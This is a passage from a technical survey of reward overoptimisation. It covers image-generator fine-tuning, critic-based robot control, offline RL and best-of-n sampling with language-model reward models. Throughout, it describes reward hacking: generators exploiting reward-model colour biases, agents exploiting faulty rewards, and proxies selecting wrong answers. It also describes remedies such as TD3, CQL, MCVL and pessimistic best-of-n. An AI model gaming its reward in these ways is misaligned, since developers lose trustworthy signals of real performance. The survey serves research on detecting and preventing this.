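| ReFL | Yes | 0.298 | 0.656 | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | Yes | 0.296 | 0.636 | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | No | 0.297 | 0.585 | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align | Yes | 0.294 | 0.668 | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | Yes | 0.289 | 0.665 | 29.4% | 5.3 |

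ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO reached almost the same predicted reward, so they are easy to compare. All three lowered the annotators' ratings. DanceGRPO, which does not use the reward model's gradient, was rated between the two methods that do, but its GenEval score fell the most and it used 20 to 30 times as much computing time. Training without the gradient was slower here, and there is no sign that it was safer at a given level of reward.

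Liang and colleagues got better results from gradient methods, also on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward. LeapAlign raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.308 to 0.409. It also raised the score from HPSv3, a newer reward model not used in training, from 13.5 to 15.8, while DanceGRPO reached 14.8. In a separate run on prompts resembling GenEval's, LeapAlign raised the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.74. MixGRPO, the better of two score-only methods, reached 0.72 with the same reward model, prompts and number of updates.

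These gains are hard to reconcile with the decline that Shen and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev with ReFL, using the same reward model and ordinary prompts, but their GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.66. Their HPSv2.1 score also went much higher, to 0.393. The two teams used different versions of ReFL and different settings, so the side effects seem to depend on details of training as well as on access to the gradient.

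The teams also measured success differently. In their main comparisons, Liang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues relied on automatic evaluators, which can share the training reward's errors. HPSv2 and PickScore, for example, both started from the same image-and-text network. Even so, a gain on one evaluator may carry over only partly to another. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score by less than a quarter as much as training on HPSv2.

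The best evidence for score-only training comes from a different task, in which generators learn to produce in a few steps what the original model produced in many. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) rewarded generators for making images similar to the original model's, as measured by one or more fixed neural networks. They compared PPO with direct differentiation using the same reward, starting weights and number of passes through the training data.

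The main quality metric was FID, which measures how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real ones, so lower is better. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, PPO reached 27.4 with one similarity network and 26.4 with four, while direct differentiation reached 31.8 with one and 29.6 with four. PPO also did better on ImageNet, another image collection, but the gaps were not much larger than the variation between runs. PPO covered more of the variety in the real images in every comparison, although direct differentiation did slightly better on COCO by one of the other diversity measures.

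This supports the claim that less access gives better outcomes, but the two methods also differed in other ways. The gradient version used a truncated chain to fit in memory and added no noise during sampling. PPO also led to reward hacking. Its reward kept rising after image quality had levelled off, and longer training produced visible artefacts.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an earlier hypothesis that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward's gradient. But its own experiments with reinforcement learning still produced unrealistic images full of artefacts under a wide range of rewards. Speed can explain part of the difference between the two approaches, because a gradient method reaches any given score sooner and so may be further into overoptimisation after the same number of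 updates.

### Typical exploits

Each reward model leaves recognisable traces in the images of generators trained on it. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. Reward models also tend to give higher scores to smooth images with little fine detail. A generator can raise its score by applying the high-scoring look to every image, whatever the prompt.

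Loss of variety is equally common. When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score with 45 animal names as prompts, the images improved at first, then became nearly identical. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) lists repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns as other frequent results, and attributes them to using the same reward signal for every denoising step, although early and late steps have different roles.

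Some of Clark and colleagues' experiments show how directly a generator can learn a predictor's weaknesses. In one, they trained a generator to draw mice that an image classifier would label as cats. The mice kept their shape but acquired cat-like fur, which was enough because the classifier relied heavily on texture. In another, they rewarded images that were hard to compress. Too much training filled the images with fine texture, and an octopus grew more than eight arms.

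Training on preferences also improved how well generators followed some prompts. A generator trained on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original model did so less than half the time. But the trained generator sometimes drew elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Tighkhorshid and colleagues chose the training length by measuring FID on held-out images, since the reward did not show when quality stopped improving. This works only if the developer has a second measure that the training has not corrupted. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that early stopping halts training before the collapse but does not remove its causes.

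According to *GARDO* (2025), a KL penalty can prevent the worst reward hacking but often slows learning and discourages exploration. Clark and colleagues preferred to weaken the changes after training by multiplying the LoRA matrices by a number below 1. When they trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore, this worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. They could also try many strengths after a single training run, whereas each KL penalty strength needed its own run. The test used a second reward model, so it does not show that people would agree.

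LeapAlign limits the reward itself by minimising max(0, λ − r), which has zero gradient once an image's score r passes the threshold λ. Liang and colleagues set λ to 0.55, but the trained model averaged only 0.409 on the test prompts. The limit probably affected few images, so their results provide little evidence about how well it prevents reward hacking.

Using several reward models makes it harder to exploit the errors of any one of them. In Tighkhorshid and colleagues' experiments with direct differentiation, using four similarity networks instead of one improved FID on both image collections. On ImageNet, however, the share of real images with a similar generated image fell from 80% to 68%. Shen and colleagues argue that combining models with opposite colour biases only balances the biases, while their relative reward is meant to remove them.

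The table above supports the relative reward. Direct-Align, which lacked the relative reward, lowered the share of images rated "excellent" to 3.9%, while SRPO raised that share to 29.4%. SRPO did not increase the ordinary HPSv2.1 score, so a developer relying on that score would have had no reason to choose it. The ratings call for caution because Shen and colleagues designed the study themselves and had trained SRPO towards realism and detail, which were among the qualities the annotators judged.

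Attempts to restore variety directly were less successful. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor during training, but the images still became alike. Adding a reward for differences between images increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and made the images look overly stylised.

### Why text blocks this route

A language model picks one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. If a small change in the weights raises a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.31, the sampled token will usually stay the same, and so will the reward model's score. Occasionally the token changes and the score jumps. The derivative through the sampled text is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Liang and colleagues say this is why reinforcement learning for language models relies on policy gradients.

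A relaxation replaces the abrupt choice with a smooth one. The best known, Gumbel-softmax, starts from an exact way of sampling: add a random number g_k from the Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each token k, and pick the token with the largest total. It then replaces the last step with a softmax,

w_k = exp((log π_k + g_k) / τ) / Σ exp((log π_j + g_j) / τ),

where the temperature τ controls how close the result is to a single choice. The weights w_k mix the vectors that represent the tokens, and the reward model takes in the mixture. The score now varies smoothly with the policy's weights.

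Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers added to their log-probabilities are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. The second token has the largest total. At τ = 1, the mixture contains 37% of the first token, 54% of the second and 9% of the third. At τ = 0.1, the second token's share rises to 98%. At τ = 0.01, the other tokens' shares and the gradient are practically zero.

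At a high temperature, the reward model receives blends of words that no real text contains, and training may find blends that score well but correspond to no good answer. A low temperature produces nearly real tokens, but the gradient is close to zero for most samples and very large for a few. A simpler method, often called soft tokens, omits the random numbers and averages the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, which also produces blends.

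A straight-through estimator is meant to avoid scoring mixtures of tokens. The reward model scores the real token, but the gradient comes from the smooth mixture, so the score and the gradient belong to different inputs. LeapAlign does the same with images, scoring a real picture and taking the gradient from an approximate one. Wang and colleagues observed that large gaps between the two pictures could coincide with a collapse in reward during LeapAlign training. A mixture of words can also be far from any single word, so similar failures are plausible for text.

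Length is another obstacle, because each token influences the ones after it. A 500-token answer forms a chain ten times as long as the one in which Clark and colleagues saw gradients explode, though language models may behave differently. The policy and the reward model also need a shared vocabulary, or a way to translate a blend of tokens from one vocabulary to the other.

Even a perfect relaxation would not help with a verifier such as a set of unit tests, which gives no useful gradient. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out the same limitation for images, where a developer must train a differentiable model of such a reward to differentiate through it, even when accurate feedback is already available. This replaces an exact check with a learned predictor that the policy can exploit.

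## Control policies that follow the gradient of a learned critic

The policy that controls a simulated robot usually outputs a list of real numbers, such as the torque for each joint. These numbers vary smoothly with the policy's weights, so a developer can differentiate through a predictor that scores them, as with images. This predictor is a critic, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s.

Training a control policy on the gradient of a learned critic often works well, so more access to a reward predictor does not always make outcomes worse. One difference from the image generators is that their reward models stayed fixed, while a robot's critic keeps learning from the real rewards the robot receives as it acts.

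### The deterministic policy gradient

When there are only a few possible actions, an algorithm can score each one and pick the best. This quickly becomes impractical for a robot. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, which has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions even if each joint has only three settings.

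Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, instead move the policy a small distance up the critic's slope. Let μ_θ(s) be the single action that a policy with weights θ chooses in state s. The gradient of the expected total reward is

∇_θ J = E[∇_θ μ_θ(s) ∇_a Q(s, a)], evaluated at a = μ_θ(s),

where the average runs over the states the policy visits. The second factor is the change in predicted reward for a small change in the action, and the first is the change in the action for a small change in the weights. If the predicted reward rises by 2 per unit of knee torque, and the torque rises by 3 per unit of some weight, that weight's gradient in this state is 6.

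Silver and colleagues proved that this formula is exact when Q is the true value function, even though a change in the policy also changes which states it visits. They also proved that the ordinary policy gradient approaches this formula as the policy's randomness shrinks to zero.

A learned critic is only an approximation, and Silver and colleagues warn that following its gradient may not increase the true reward. They found conditions under which a critic that is linear in the action gives exactly the right gradient. But such a critic predicts unlimited rewards for extreme actions, so it is useful only near the policy's current action.

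Lillicrap and colleagues combined this gradient with deep neural networks in an algorithm called DDPG. At every time step, DDPG does the following:

1. It takes the policy's action plus some random noise, and stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer.
2. It draws a batch of stored records and trains the critic towards the target y = r + γ Q′(s′, μ′(s′)), where r is the observed reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.
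3. It updates the policy by differentiating through the critic.

Q′ and μ′ are target networks, copies of the critic and policy that change slowly to keep the target stable. Without them, DDPG learned very poorly in many environments. Only r in the target comes from the environment. The rest is the critic's estimate for the next state, so an error in the estimate for one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

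DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks with the same settings, and some runs beat a planner that had full access to the simulator's physics. The critic's estimates matched the true returns on simple tasks but were worse on harder ones, although the policies were still good. In a car-racing game, DDPG learned to complete a lap in only some runs.

### Overestimation and TD3

Regressional Goodhart also affects critics. If ten actions are all worth exactly 0 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5.

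Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that following a critic's gradient also tends to make the critic's estimates too high for the new policy, unless they were too low to begin with. A small step along the critic's gradient raises the critic's estimate at least as much as an equal step along the true gradient would, but it raises the true value no more than that step would. Small errors accumulate over time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an optimistic error of 0.01 at every step adds up to an overestimate of 1.

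To check whether this happens in practice, they trained DDPG on two simulated walking robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the returns from 1,000 episodes. The estimates were clearly too high on both robots.

They also varied the speed of the target networks. The critic's estimates converged at every speed when the policy was fixed, but diverged with fast-moving target networks when the policy was learning from the critic. The divergence therefore came from a feedback loop in which errors in the critic made the policy worse, and the worse policy led to further errors in the critic.

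Their algorithm, TD3, makes three changes to DDPG. It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

y = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′, ã), Q₂′(s′, ã)).

When the target uses the minimum of two critics' estimates, an action gets an inflated target only if both critics overrate it. The minimum may be too low, but the policy avoids underrated actions, so training does not reinforce the error. The minimum also favours states where the critics are more accurate. If their errors are independent, the minimum averages 0.56 below the true value when the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.06 below when it is 0.1. But the two critics learn from the same replay buffer, so they can share mistakes.

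TD3 also updates the policy only once for every two critic updates, so the critic's errors can shrink before the policy changes again.

The remaining change adds a little random noise to the action ã in the target. A deterministic policy can settle on a narrow spike in the critic's estimates, and the noise averages each spike with the estimates for nearby actions. If the critic assigns a value of 10 to just 1% of the nearby actions and 0 to the rest, the spike adds only 0.1 to the average target.

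None of these changes reduces the policy's access to the critic's gradient, because TD3 still differentiates through one of its critics. The table compares TD3's best average return over ten runs with those of DDPG, which used the same network design and settings, and PPO, which uses its critic only as a baseline.

| Task | TD3 | DDPG | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,637 | 8,577 | 1,795 |
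| Hopper | 3,564 | 1,860 | 2,165 |
| Walker2d | 4,683 | 3,098 | 3,317 |
| Ant | 4,372 | 889 | 1,083 |

DDPG did worse than PPO on three of the four tasks, while TD3 did better on all of them. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient access, because Fujimoto and colleagues tuned DDPG themselves but took PPO from a public code library. PPO also discards old experience, so a limit of one million time steps puts it at a disadvantage.

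Removing one change at a time showed that the second critic mattered most. Without it, the average return at the end of training fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant and from 4,565 to 2,579 on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah the return rose slightly, so overestimation does not always lower the return. Removing either of the other changes reduced the return less, with the largest drop on Hopper, from 3,305 to about 2,400.

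### How a fresh trial corrects the critic

Suppose a robot takes a single action a between 0 and 2, and its true reward is a(2 − a). The best action is a = 1, which earns 1. The critic is trained on only two trials, a = 0 with a reward of 0 and a = 0.5 with a reward of 0.75. It fits the line 1.5a, which matches both exactly.

The line slopes upward everywhere, so a policy that starts at 0.5 and follows the gradient keeps raising the action. The true reward rises to 1, then falls as the policy passes the best action. The policy stops at a = 2, where the critic predicts 3 and the true reward is 0.

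When the robot tries a = 2, it receives a reward of 0, and the critic gets a third data point. The only quadratic curve through all three points is a(2 − a), so a critic that can fit quadratics now matches the true reward exactly. Its slope at a = 2 is −2, so the policy moves back to a = 1.

The correction works only if the critic is flexible enough to use the new information. The straight line that best fits the three points slopes slightly downward, so a critic limited to straight lines would send the policy to a = 0, where the reward is also 0.

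Training on the critic's scores alone would also have led the policy towards a = 2. The trial there is what exposes the error.

Ordinary training supplies such trials automatically, because the policy goes on to take the actions the critic overrates. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) suggests that overestimates can help exploration by drawing the policy into unfamiliar situations, where new data corrects them. This assumes that a bad trial does little harm, which may not be true for a physical robot.

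### Training from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try anything new. In the example above, the policy would stay at a = 2 and the critic would keep predicting 3.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call this kind of mistake extrapolation error. The critic's target includes Q′(s′, μ′(s′)), the estimated value of the action the policy would take next. If the dataset contains no similar action, that estimate can be arbitrarily wrong, and training then copies the error into the values of earlier states.

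A DDPG agent can perform poorly when it learns only from data that another agent collected. In one experiment, two DDPG agents trained on Hopper at the same time. One controlled the robot and collected the data, while the other learned from the same data but never acted. Each agent trained its policy by following the gradient of its own critic, but the agent that never acted did much worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the other agent's remained stable.

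This is strong evidence that gradient access alone does not determine the outcome, because both agents had the same access but only one could test its critic's mistakes. Gradient access therefore has to be judged together with how recent the true feedback is. An image generator trained on a fixed reward model is in a similar position to the second agent, unless its developers collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model.

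DDPG also did poorly on two other datasets, one with a million steps of varied, noisy experience and one with a million steps from an expert policy. With the expert data, it soon started choosing actions the expert would not have taken, because the critic overestimated their value.

Offline training can also fail when no gradient passes through the action. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested methods on Atari games, where the algorithm picks the highest-scoring move from a short list. Existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data. They also did worse than DQN, a standard method, when it was trained by playing the games.

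One remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. BCQ, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced, trains a generative model to propose actions similar to those in the dataset. A second network adjusts each proposal within a small range by following the critic's gradient, and BCQ picks the result with the highest estimated value. BCQ was the only method they tested that matched or beat the policy that collected the data on every task, though simple imitation did better when the data came from an expert.

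Another remedy is to make the critic pessimistic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's usual training loss:

α (E_{a∼μ}[Q(s, a)] − E_{a∼data}[Q(s, a)]).

Here μ is a distribution that favours actions with high estimated values, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the penalty lowers the estimates for those actions and raises them for recorded ones. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions and with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value does not exceed its true value on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this method, CQL, as a stronger form of the pessimism in TD3's minimum.

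The table compares CQL with imitation of the recorded actions and with SAC, a relative of DDPG that also rewards randomness in the policy. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Dataset | SAC | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Walker2d, moderately skilled | 0.9 | 6.6 | 79.2 |
| Walker2d, random and expert mixed | 0.8 | 0.7 | 91.1 |
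| HalfCheetah, random | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |

SAC failed almost completely on the expert Hopper data, although it had the second-best Hopper score in the TD3 comparison, where it could collect its own experience. Its scores were closest to CQL's on random data, perhaps because random actions cover more of the action space, so the critic extrapolates less.

CQL achieved these gains without restricting the policy's use of the critic. But pessimism can also keep a policy from improving. In the a(2 − a) example, a critic that lowered its estimates for every untried action would keep the policy at a = 0.5, where it would reliably earn 0.75 but never find the higher reward at a = 1. Pessimism also doesn't make up for every weakness in the data. CQL still scored close to zero on several tasks with a simulated robotic hand.

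### Controllers based on diffusion and flow models

Many recent controllers generate each action from noise in several steps, as image generators do. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that differentiating the critic's score through all these steps takes a lot of computation and can be unstable. The paper proposes training the policy without the critic, then using the critic's gradient to adjust each action while the policy generates it.

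Other methods shorten the path the gradient has to travel. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy that produces an action in one step. *Q-Flow* (2026) criticises an earlier one-step method for limiting the range of behaviour the policy can represent. *Q-VGM* (2026) keeps the multi-step policy but uses the critic's gradient only at the last few steps, much as DRaFT-K did for images.

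Recent methods still use the older protections against a faulty critic. *Aligning Flow Map Policies with Optimal Q-Guidance* (2026) trains its critics on the lower of two estimates, as TD3 does. *QF3* (2026) collects new experience but still limits the critic's influence, so that updates stay near actions in the replay buffer. This resembles BCQ's restriction and suggests that even with new feedback, the policy still needs a limit on how far it moves between corrections.

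### When the fresh reward is wrong

A new trial corrects the critic only if the measured reward reflects the real goal. Suppose that in the a(2 − a) example the action a = 2 also jams a sensor, which then reports a reward of 3. The trial would confirm the critic's mistake, and the policy would stay at a = 2.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) addresses this problem by checking new experience before the agent learns from it. The method, MCVL, first trains a reward model and a critic on experience that contains no reward hacking. When a new record's reward differs enough from the reward model's prediction, MCVL makes two temporary copies of the agent. It trains one on the existing data and the other on the same data plus the new record. It then scores both policies with the current reward model and critic,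 and keeps the record only if including it did not lower the score.

In one test, an agent should move a box upward, but a faulty cell gives five points for an action that moves the box down. An agent that learns from this reward will press the cell repeatedly. The reward model and critic already rate moving the box up higher, so they give the policy of pressing the cell a lower score, and MCVL discards the record. If the cell that gives the five points does not interfere with moving the box up, MCVL accepts them.

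Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four small grid worlds and three simulated robots with deliberately faulty rewards. The standard algorithms, including TD3 on the robots, exploited the faults. With MCVL, agents performed about as well as those trained on the true reward.

The method had to look ahead at what the agent would learn. A version that compared the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent reward hacking, because one update barely changed the policy. Discarding suspicious records worked better than giving them a large negative reward. The penalties stayed in the training data and kept the temporary copies from learning the exploit, so the comparison could no longer detect it.

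Freezing the reward model after initial training, without checking new records, was enough in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the frozen model contained errors. In one run with the four-legged Ant robot, the predicted return rose far above any achievable return while true performance collapsed.

When an observed reward contradicts the critic, TD3 corrects the critic, while MCVL may reject the observation. Which is better depends on whether the reward signal or the critic is more reliable.

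Without the initial clean data, MCVL gave no protection. Collecting this data in the grid worlds required a version with the exploit removed, but random actions were enough for the robots because they rarely triggered the faults. In most tests, MCVL also used the true simulator to score the two policies, and the checks made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that MCVL would not stop an exploit that the reward model already scores highly, as with the racing boat that circled to collect bonuses.

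## One reward model used to choose answers and to train

Developers of language models often train a reward model once and then leave it fixed, like the critic in offline reinforcement learning. They can train the policy on the reward model's scores, or leave the policy unchanged and use the scores only to choose among its answers. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

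Best-of-n uses the reward model to choose among the policy's answers and does not change the policy's weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on the same reward model and found that the true reward rose and then fell under both. This is some evidence against the idea that giving the policy less access to the reward model always leads to better outcomes.

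### Replacing human judges with a gold reward model

Detecting overoptimisation requires measuring the true reward at many points, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. Instead of human judges, Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with six billion parameters and defined its scores as the true reward. They called this model the gold reward model.

The researchers used the gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy was usually a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations of following instructions.

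Gao and colleagues then optimised the policy's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and measured the gold score of the results. Neither method differentiates through the proxy.

The design measures only how much the proxy differs from its labels. Human labels also differ from what the raters want, for example when a rater prefers an answer that only looks correct. The gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, so their errors may have been more alike than those of a reward model and a human.

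### How far best-of-n can search

Best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely as it was before. If a fraction u of the policy's answers score below a given answer, and no two answers tie, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives the KL divergence from the original policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues state this as an equality, but in general it is an upper limit, because ties and repeated answers make the true value smaller. The limit is about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural) at n = 16, 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion answers to each prompt. Best-of-n therefore stays near the original policy, whereas in reinforcement learning each update starts from the result of the previous one,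 so the distance keeps growing.

Staying close does not prevent overoptimisation. In the earlier example with three answers, the policy gave the correct answer 30% of the time and an exploit with a slightly higher predicted reward 1% of the time. Best-of-n on the same policy and reward model gives these results:

| n | KL limit (nats) | Correct | Wrong, in the favoured style | Plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
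| 1 | 0 | 30% | 1% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 73% | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 37% | 63% | almost 0% |
| 500 | 5.2 | 0.7% | 99.3% | almost 0% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 10. With 100 samples the exploit usually appears at least once, and best-of-n chooses it whenever it does.

Gao and colleagues report results for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of only −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, however. With 30,000 samples, the proxy chose an answer about a pothole, which had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

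### The fitted curves

Averages over many prompts follow a much smoother pattern. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and let R(d) be the average gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β. A larger α makes the true reward rise faster as the policy moves away from its starting point, and a larger β makes the gains shrink and turn into losses sooner. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

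For example, suppose best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. If β is 0.4 instead, the gain peaks at 0.63 with about 12 samples. A developer who draws 100 samples would stop well short of the peak in the first case and go well past it in the second.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted later results up to n = 60,000 well. The formula for reinforcement learning probably does not hold near the start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

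They also attributed the shortfall in α to the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If the proxy's noise is independent of the true reward, normally distributed, and has the same variance as the true reward, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy score, so the noise slows the gains but cannot reverse them. They attributed the decline governed by β mostly to the extremal form, but did not test this explanation separately.

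### Training compared with choosing

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Part of the reason may be that training can change the policy in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing how hard different methods have optimised.

The methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak. Best-of-n, which has less access to the reward model, thus had the lower best result, and it still overoptimised. Its practical advantage is that a developer who draws 16 samples knows in advance how far the output can move, and can reduce n later without retraining.

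Direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the human comparisons without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. Both formulas describe a reward that rises and then falls, which matters more than the choice between them.

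### The proxy's size and data

Larger proxies were harder to exploit in Gao and colleagues' experiments. As the proxy grew, β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline.

More data also helped, although α and β followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not change it.

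In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy did not overoptimise more. The larger policy, with six billion parameters, started out better and gained less than the usual one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a formula for the effect of data. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let K be the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They proved that the average gain in true reward is at most

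σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term limits how far the policy can move. At n = 16, it caps the gain at about 1.9 standard deviations, even with a perfect reward model. The second term is a limit set by the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among the ones compared. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, so if p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 37%.

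To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded its highest gold score under best-of-n, with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, while M itself explained 57.1%. But log M explained 99.0%, so these results barely distinguish the two logarithmic formulas. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the square root.

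According to this theory, the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger budget risks overoptimisation, and a smaller one wastes some of the data. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a calculated approximation to KL-penalised training, but did not train any policies.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given KL, but its gold score at that KL did not measurably improve. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle sooner and closer to its starting point, which affected the gold score much like stopping an unpenalised run early.

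A penalty can therefore prevent a long run from passing the peak, but in this experiment it did not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why.

### Pessimistic best-of-n

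Yu and colleagues limited the decline on GSM8K by lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers. This applies the pessimism used in offline critics to complete answers.

They train a small network to reproduce the activations of one of the reward model's layers, using ordinary answers from the policy. The network learns to do this well for typical answers and badly for unusual ones. They then choose the answer with the highest value of

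r(y) − λ e(y),

where r is the reward model's score, e is the small network's squared error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one answer has a reward of 2.0 and an error of 1.5, and another has a reward of 1.5 and an error of 0.2. With λ = 0.8, the adjusted scores are 0.80 and 1.34, so the more familiar answer wins.

The table gives the peak accuracy and, after the arrow, the accuracy at 512 samples. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K questions. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BBH-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

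| Benchmark | Reward only | Familiarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Pessimism reduced the decline on all three benchmarks. But choosing the most familiar answer, without the reward model, scored higher than using the reward model alone on all three and higher than combining them on two. These results are stronger evidence that this reward model was poor outside grade-school mathematics than that pessimism would improve a good reward model.

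The small network has to imitate the reward model. When it learned to imitate a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues (2025) limits how far the distribution of chosen answers can move from the policy's own. Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. Their own penalty has some of the same problem, since a correct but original solution may also look unfamiliar.

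### Refreshing the reward model

New labels can reduce a reward model's uncertainty, which pessimism leaves in place. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave early evidence for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the game score or other true reward. People compared clips of one or two seconds, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and a policy-gradient method trained the agent on the reward model's scores. The researchers collected new comparisons throughout training.

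In one test, Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game. The agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The early labels covered only situations that an unskilled agent reaches, and the reward model captured only part of the goal.

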